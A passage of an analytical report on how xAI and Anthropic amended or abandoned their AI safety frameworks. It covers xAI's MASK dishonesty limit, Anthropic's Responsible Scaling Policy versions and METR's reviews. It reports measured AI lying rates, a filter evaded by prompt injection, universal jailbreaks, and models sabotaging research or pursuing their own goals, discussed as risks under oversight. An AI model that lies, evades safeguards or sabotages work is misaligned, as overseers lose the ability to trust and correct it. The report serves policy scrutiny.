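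xAI broke the rule almost at once. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 for a new coding model, where the limit was 50. The formal launch came two days later. In the announcement, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the company wrote that it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename sonic. Developers were therefore using some version of the model at about the time xAI published the rule.

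The model card does not mention the rule. In it, xAI argues that the result does "not currently pose serious concerns" because it built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But xAI also writes that it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project, takes xAI's position to be that the threshold did not apply. That is a fair reading of what the company did, but xAI never claims an exemption in the card, and the framework contains none for coding models. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, which act on computers with less supervision than a chatbot.

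AI Lab Watch noticed the violation, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the week California's governor signed Senate Bill 53. xAI had not replied when AI Lab Watch reposted its criticism in September, a week after first publishing it.

An instruction to be honest improved honesty by only about 12% in the MASK paper's trials, far too little to bring the model's score of 71.9 below 50. To comply, xAI would probably have had to retrain the model or hold it back, just as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and other coding tools were about to offer it to their users.

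xAI's practice departed from its policy, but this was not the simplest kind of ceremonial adoption, in which a company never runs the tests it has promised. xAI ran the test, though it thought the result mattered little for this model, and published a score that anyone could compare with its rule. A company concerned only with appearances could have left the test out, as xAI did with its tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias on the same model. But the result did not change the decision to release. xAI may have decided that the rule was unsuitable for a coding model, or it may not have checked the rule. Either way, it could simply have amended the framework and explained why.

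### What happened to the rule

xAI's next major model passed narrowly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, reports a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.46 for the version that does not. Gallagher's account calls the 49% an "honesty rate", but the card is clear that it measures lying. Grok 4 had scored 0.43, so the new model lied more often than the old one, although the card says that honesty training had reduced its lying. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by about three percentage points in either direction, so 0.49 is indistinguishable from a score just over the limit.

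The same card reports that xAI's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions, which would satisfy the framework's limit of 1 in 20 for such questions. When the testers disguised the questions with prompt injection (added text meant to mislead the system), the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The framework does not specify whether the limit applies to disguised questions. The card also discloses that xAI's earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only the English prompts, which suggests that someone was checking the results carefully.

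On 30 December 2025 xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and said it complied with California's law. The company kept both numerical rules word for word. It had broken the MASK rule four months earlier by releasing a coding model, but it had neither added an exception for such models nor acknowledged the violation.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.27 on a "modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. It gives the same figure for Grok 4 as before, 0.43, so the comparison may mix two versions of the test. xAI published no score for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because the test interferes with the instructions each copy receives. xAI deployed that mode anyway, although the rule applied to "system deployment".

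The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June dropped both numerical rules and set no new numerical threshold for releasing a model. xAI will now develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after considering risk tiers and a safety margin that the document does not define. On paper this is broader than the old rule, since it covers development as well as release. The new text also adds a full risk assessment at least once a year and a category for harmful manipulation. But outsiders could check the old rule by comparing 71.9 with 50, and they have no similar way to check whether a risk is "acceptable". Because the central promise changed, the new version replaced the old framework rather than amending it.

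Commercial pressure explains the original violation better than it explains the deletion of the MASK rule. xAI's latest published score was far below the limit, so the rule was not about to delay a release. The framework takes much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice, which suggests that legal duties influenced the change. California's law had also made precise promises riskier by requiring companies to comply with the frameworks they publish.

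xAI may also have learned that MASK was a poor test. In August 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) introduced "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.90% and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67%. The change is reasonable, because a model playing a press officer may be following instructions and not trying to deceive anyone. If most of the coding model's lies were of this kind, the violation of August 2025 was partly a fault of the test. xAI could settle the question by grading the old answers again under the new method, but the card gives no such result. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to under 2% came from more honest models and how much from the new grading.

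### What shared wording can prove

xAI's June 2026 framework also shows how hard it is to trace the source of a company's wording. Its first category of risk covers weapons of mass destruction, and its definition includes the phrase "development, preparation, and/or execution". Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, defines the category in almost identical words. The two definitions share seventeen consecutive words, so the companies are very unlikely to have written them independently.

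xAI may have copied it from Google DeepMind, whose version came first, or both companies may have used an earlier text. Common sources are easy to find. METR (2025) released an example framework for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the European code and partly from its own survey, and put it in the public domain so that anyone could reuse the language. Companies that borrowed from it would resemble one another even if none had read a rival's framework. Consultants or employees who moved between companies could produce the same result.

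Looser similarities are weaker evidence that one company followed another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have a weapons threshold that concerns help for people with some scientific or technical training. One company may have followed another, but each could also have chosen this threshold independently. Experts can already do much of the dangerous work without an AI model, and people with no training might fail even with one, so people with some training are an obvious group to base the threshold on.

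As with the hospitals, proof that a company copied its framework would not show that it adopted the framework for appearances. A company may also fail to follow a framework it wrote itself. xAI released a model that did not meet its MASK rule, which began as an example in the company's own draft.

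## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from amendment to replacement

xAI broke a rule in its framework and then kept the rule for months without comment. Anthropic has behaved almost the other way round. It has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it logs the changes in public, and in 2024 it listed the ways in which it had fallen short of its own rules. In February 2026 it also gave up the policy's central promise, which was to stop training or deploying models if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

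### Nine versions

Anthropic's update log (2026) lists the effective date of every version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* through 3.3. The changelog at the end of the policy itself (Anthropic, 2026) adds version 3.4, which appears to be the latest.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | More flexible rules for tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI research |
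| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite; pause commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Research threshold and freedom to pause clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | New oversight powers for the company's trust |
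| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Research threshold revised; reporting rules adjusted |

The first four revisions took 889 days and the next four took 134, but the later four changed only a few passages each. Version 3.0 is the only replacement in the list, because it changed both the structure of the policy and its central promise. Version 2.0 rewrote much of the testing system but kept the if-then form and the promise to pause, so it counts as a large amendment.

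### What the first version promised

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put this more directly, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

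The promise always included an escape clause, which Williams and Freund traced through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version covered very few situations. It allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in circumstances where AI could help to stop it.

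### Version 2.0 and the first year's shortfalls

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reported how well it had followed version 1.0. It had found four shortfalls, and in each case version 2.0 loosened or clarified the relevant rule.

Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the deadline to six months and clarified how to calculate it. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

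Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Under version 2.0, the company no longer had to name its tests in advance, but had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

Some tests had lacked basic techniques for elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability), such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Version 1.0 had set the computing power to be used for elicitation at 1%. Under version 2.0, the company was to match the effort a likely attacker would make.

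The last shortfall concerned a safety margin. Anthropic had promised that its tests would give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and it said that nobody could yet predict such distances with confidence. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

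Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. The need for flexibility fits some of the shortfalls better than others. Dropping the numerical margin was reasonable because a promise to keep a margin that nobody can measure protects no one, although the change also removed a reminder of how little the company knew about how close it was to danger. The missing elicitation techniques, however, were well known and required few resources, so Anthropic could have responded by making them compulsory. A three-day delay hardly requires three more months, so the case for extending the deadline depends on the claim about rushed testing. That claim is plausible, but the company did not publish a comparison of hurried and unhurried tests.

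Other changes strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and new internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. It downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", which leads to further tests and faster preparation but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. It also widened the escape clause, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, it promised to press the American government for regulation. The eleven notable changes described in the company's changelog did not include the wider escape clause.

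Learning is still the best explanation for version 2.0. Anthropic gave reasons from its own experience, in enough detail for outsiders to dispute them. It also voluntarily disclosed failures that outsiders could not have discovered. The looser rules saved staff time, but there is little sign that they allowed a release the earlier rules would have blocked, since Anthropic said its models had not yet reached the thresholds that required ASL-3.

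### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Version 2.1 was a smaller amendment, but it removed Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It acknowledged the deletion in the policy's changelog but mentioned only the additions in its notice on the update page.

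Version 2.2 followed six weeks later and changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, and it had excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly the most capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, it activated the standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

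Anthropic argued that neither group mattered much for the dangers that ASL-3 addressed. The threat from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The threat from automated research came mostly from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

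Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic at the time for weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply. He also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic counted employees with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated insiders, and he thought they might make up a large share of its staff.

Anthropic's argument may be right, but it does not explain why the change came when it did. The reasoning about jailbreaks and theft would have applied equally well in October 2024, when the company rewrote the standard and clarified which attackers it covered. Anthropic reported no new finding in between, but it now had a model that required the standard.

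A later account from inside the company supports this reading. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and led the drafting of version 3.0, recalled that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

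The amendment settled a real confusion in favour of the reading that allowed the release to go ahead. Without it, Anthropic might have had to delay its new flagship model or release it in breach of the policy. Commercial pressure explains the timing better than learning does, even if the new rule was more sensible.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

In the old policy, Anthropic named the safeguards it would need as its models improved and promised to have them in time. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone.

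The pause commitment and the higher safety levels disappeared in the split. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for safeguards already in place, having found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It also moved security strong enough to stop theft by most states, which the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4, from its own obligations to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and the references to cyberattacks without giving a reason.

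Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in operation. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a confidential channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

A Risk Report is a public assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, which the company must publish every three to six months. It covers every public model, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has more than sixty pages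 on misaligned models alone. It argues for eight numbered claims, including that threats from deliberately engineered misalignment are low, and then lists ways the assessment could be wrong.

If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rival models already pose similar dangers, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must then approve the report. Outside review is required only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions.

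Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of one goal, which was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that matched the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty. The bounty pays outsiders to defeat Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal. The company publicly grades itself on its goals and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot reach them, but missing one does not stop any training or release.

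Together these documents changed the policy from one about what Anthropic must do before it proceeds to one mostly about what it must disclose. In 2025, readers could in principle tell if the company broke its promise. Risk Reports give them much more information about the models, but a reader who concludes that the risk is too high can't cite a rule that Anthropic has broken.

### The competitor clauses

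Version 3.0 also reversed the old escape clause. Under version 2.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker promises and adds to them in three situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on models still to come. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Until it can, it must delay its work for as long as the lead lasts. In the second case, every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic promises to match them, again delaying if necessary. In the third, one rival adopts a better safeguard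 that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that none of the clauses requires a delay in the most likely situation, where Anthropic has a close rival with weaker safety measures. If the two companies were a month apart and the rival had poor security, for example, Anthropic would not clearly be in the lead, its rivals would not all have strong measures, and there would be no better measures to copy. The promises about delay therefore apply when Anthropic would lose little by delaying or when everyone else is being careful too.

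Karnofsky described these clauses as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks, because Anthropic can rarely know what its rivals are running internally or how well they protect it.

### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic's official argument is about collective action. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast development proceeds, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND, for instance, considers its highest security level currently out of reach without government help.

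Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim. METR's first post on the subject said that a developer might keep scaling when others posed unacceptable risks, provided it had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also thought that a pause by one company would fail as an alarm, because there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in that position would look as if it was raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would welcome the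 pause.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. Anthropic's experts might be evenly divided over whether a new model could replace a leading specialist in a state's weapons programme. Under version 2.2, answering "yes" would have required security that he believed would take a pause of perhaps years to build, while answering "no" would have required nothing further. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. Under version 3.0, the company can answer "yes" and describe the danger in a Risk Report.

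Karnofsky also thought the old goals had stopped motivating people. In his view, the work on jailbreaks for ASL-3 had gone well because the target was hard but possible, and it had brought together departments that would otherwise have had other priorities. At the next level, people could only pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or hope that the deadline would not arrive. He said that, as a runner, he gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record.

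The argument about honesty is the most original of these, but it also counts against the company. The pressure existed because the promise had serious consequences, and any such rule tempts people to deny that it applies. Removing the consequences makes it easier to be candid, but also easier to cross the line the rule drew. Mowshowitz repeated a commenter's point that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a model's abilities when the result might trigger a pause, its experiment in voluntary self-government has failed, though gracefully. Outside review is the usual remedy for this kind of bias, but Karnofsky replied that hardly any suitable reviewers exist yet. Anthropic is running trials with some, but has promised full outside review only at a very high level of capability.

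### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and honor it, keep it but invoke the escape clause when the time came, or openly drop it and offer something else. They preferred the third option. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, particularly for internal models.

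However, they thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause commitment would have attracted more attention than publishing a report that admits to high risk and then proceeding. They also worried that other companies might cite the change to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open. And they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that would have been easy to keep, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before deploying any model above a certain capability.

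The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the effect of abandoning the old commitments as well as the merits of the new text. In the earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder, both among AI companies and with governments. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, also objected that the company had gone back on promises others relied on. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy was an explicit commitment and that they should hold the company to it.

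The company's defenders reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the escape clause made every promise conditional. Both points are true, but Anthropic did not use the escape clause; it changed the policy before the clause applied. In version 3.0, the company wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while others rushed ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky had considered waiting until then but decided against it because he expected nobody to be alarmed when the clause was finally invoked, and because a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal to other companies. These are good reasons to act early, but they do not help someone who took a job at Anthropic, or supported it politically, because of what it had said it would do. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wrote that he would have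 pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would treat later changes.

One can think both that version 3.0 is the better policy and that adopting it broke a promise. Williams and Freund come close to this view. They accept most of Anthropic's reasons but fault the company for not correcting a mistaken impression.

### Learning or commercial pressure

Anthropic presents version 3.0 as the product of two and a half years' experience, and much of the record supports this. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, before the company had issued version 2.1 and a year before version 3.0 took effect, so it is hard to attribute the revision to any event of early 2026. Anthropic could also cite specific findings, most importantly that its tests for biological risk had become too easy for its models and that slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results.

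These findings support only part of the change. They show that thresholds are hard to apply, which is a reason to alter the thresholds or the tests. The claim that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe is a forecast about rivals and governments, and model evaluations cannot confirm it.

The timing is also consistent with commercial pressure. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross thresholds that required the strongest safeguards within two years. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. A pause would have been very expensive. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site, Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of about $380 billion, and its revenue was growing tenfold a year.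 The site also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was giving in to market incentives.

The denial may be sincere, but in this case the two explanations are hard to separate. Karnofsky's standard for a good safety policy is the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because he believes that burdensome rules with modest benefits lead to evasion and a backlash. On that view, learning that a promise would heavily burden the business is a legitimate lesson about safety. No pause was due when the revision took effect, but it spared Anthropic a possible future delay of years.

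Legal duty played a smaller part, since Anthropic puts its statutory obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. However, Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic now calls its targets "goals" to avoid breaking laws that hold companies to their published commitments. Imitation played almost no part, because no other company had a comparable policy to copy.

### The four amendments since, and a pause

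Anthropic said the new policy would keep changing, and it amended it four times in the next four and a half months.

Version 3.1 mainly clarified the policy. Readers had found the definition of the research threshold ambiguous, so Anthropic reworded it. The company also stated explicitly that it remained free to pause regardless of what the policy required. On its update page, it said neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

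Version 3.2 made the policy stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This addresses a small part of the complaint that Anthropic evaluates its own work.

Version 3.3 is harder to classify. The threshold for novel weapons originally required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, as Mowshowitz quoted it. The current text requires damage comparable to the pandemic or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons, and this may be a harder test of ability than the old one. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

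Version 3.4 tightened some requirements and loosened others. Anthropic must now disclose each time it removes something from the public version of a Risk Report, which it was already doing. But it now has to show the complete report to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. A report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which gives Anthropic more time to prepare the report but leaves out the latest models. The most important change was the rewording of the research threshold.

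All four look like fixes for faults that people found while using a new document, which is a modest kind of learning. Anthropic published reasons for most of the edits but no test results. Version 3.0 had already removed most of the rules that could delay a release, so there was little left to weaken under commercial pressure. The officer in charge of the policy must still approve relevant releases, but outside the competitor clauses, a model doesn't have to meet any fixed standard first. Mowshowitz's complaint that the policy contains no gate before deployment at all is therefore slightly too strong.

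On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. This waiting period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

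This supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic kept the option to pause when it gave up the commitment. The step is narrower than the old policy envisaged, however, because it applies only to general release, whereas the old promise also covered training. Announcing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and described the company's measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. The statistician Olle Häggström thought them far too small, and wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of 14 days left him nearly speechless. Since the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it without amending its policy.

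## How Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was reworded and then met

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in five of its eight revisions, more often than any other threshold in the policy. In November 2026 it decided that it had met the latest version, although it did not think its newest released model had done so.

The threshold concerns a feedback loop in which AI models do much of the work of building better models, so each generation can help produce the next one sooner. The abilities covered by Anthropic's other thresholds, such as designing new biological weapons, could then arrive before anyone is prepared for them.

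| Version | What counted as crossing | What crossing required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A model can copy itself and survive on its own | ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Upper level: it can dramatically speed up effective scaling | Lower level: ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment. Upper level: safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
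| 3.0 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A list of planned measures; competitor clauses; outside review if the Risk Report omits too much |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest earlier pace, and further acceleration must be likely | As in 3.0 |

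### From self-copying to research

The first version had no threshold for AI research. Its nearest equivalent concerned autonomous replication, which Anthropic tested with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that a model with these abilities would not need ASL-3 safeguards, so in version 2.0 it downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint.

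Anthropic added the research threshold in the same revision because rapid advances might outpace its ability to evaluate its own models, and because a model that could automate AI research might soon be able to automate research in other fields.

In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A company could probably hand its most junior research work to a model well before its overall progress sped up dramatically, so the lower level would give some warning of the upper one. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic also had to write what it called an affirmative case, identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

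On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so it could publish one for Opus 4.6 without first settling whether the model had crossed the lower level.

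Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level.

### One threshold, with different consequences

The single threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) resembled the old upper level. Anthropic called it a "working operationalization" and wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding measures. Anthropic had just removed an earlier threshold, though perhaps not one that was easier to measure.

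The consequences of meeting the threshold changed more than its definition did. Anthropic now lists measures it plans to take at this level, including ambitious security research and a system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But it describes the list as an overview of plans set out elsewhere, and it had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it decided it had met the threshold.

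The more demanding measures are now among the recommendations for the whole industry. They include safeguards that would work even against a malicious chief executive, and a strong argument that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals.

Crossing the threshold also makes a model "highly capable", the term on which the competitor clauses depend.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

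Version 3.0 did not make clear whether Anthropic meant that AI would double the rate of progress or double the productivity of its researchers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the rate of progress and gives an example. If computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Because this growth compounds, two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubles its rate of progress achieves an 81-fold increase in one year.

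Doubling the overall pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in the year to reach the 81-fold total. That is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast.

AI research requires computing power to test ideas as well as researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model in which the two matter equally, so tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimated that researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. This requirement then rises over time because they use up the easier ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough guess for the present was ten.

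On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make research on algorithms about 1.4 times as fast. Effective compute would grow about 14-fold in a year instead of 9-fold, so progress would be only about 21% faster. Someone who thought version 3.0 referred to productivity would therefore have expected Anthropic to reach the threshold far earlier.

Version 3.1 also gave Anthropic two ways to meet the threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

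The new comparison was more relevant than the old one but harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The old comparison used the period from 2018 to 2024, which is on record.

### The July revision

That comparison soon caused a problem. Suppose that good ideas become harder to find, and that without AI Anthropic's progress would fall to half its former pace, but AI tools keep the pace the same. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, so the company might have to conclude that it had crossed the threshold, even though progress has not sped up.

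Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might well continue steadily instead of accelerating. Since version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Further acceleration must now seem likely, whereas version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to it. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to capture the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep making their successors better at AI research, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

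### METR's reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research twice. Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including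 its own tests of Opus 4.6, persuaded it. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that would reveal acceleration earlier.

Anthropic did discuss such leading indicators in the August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

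METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That is surely right, since no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

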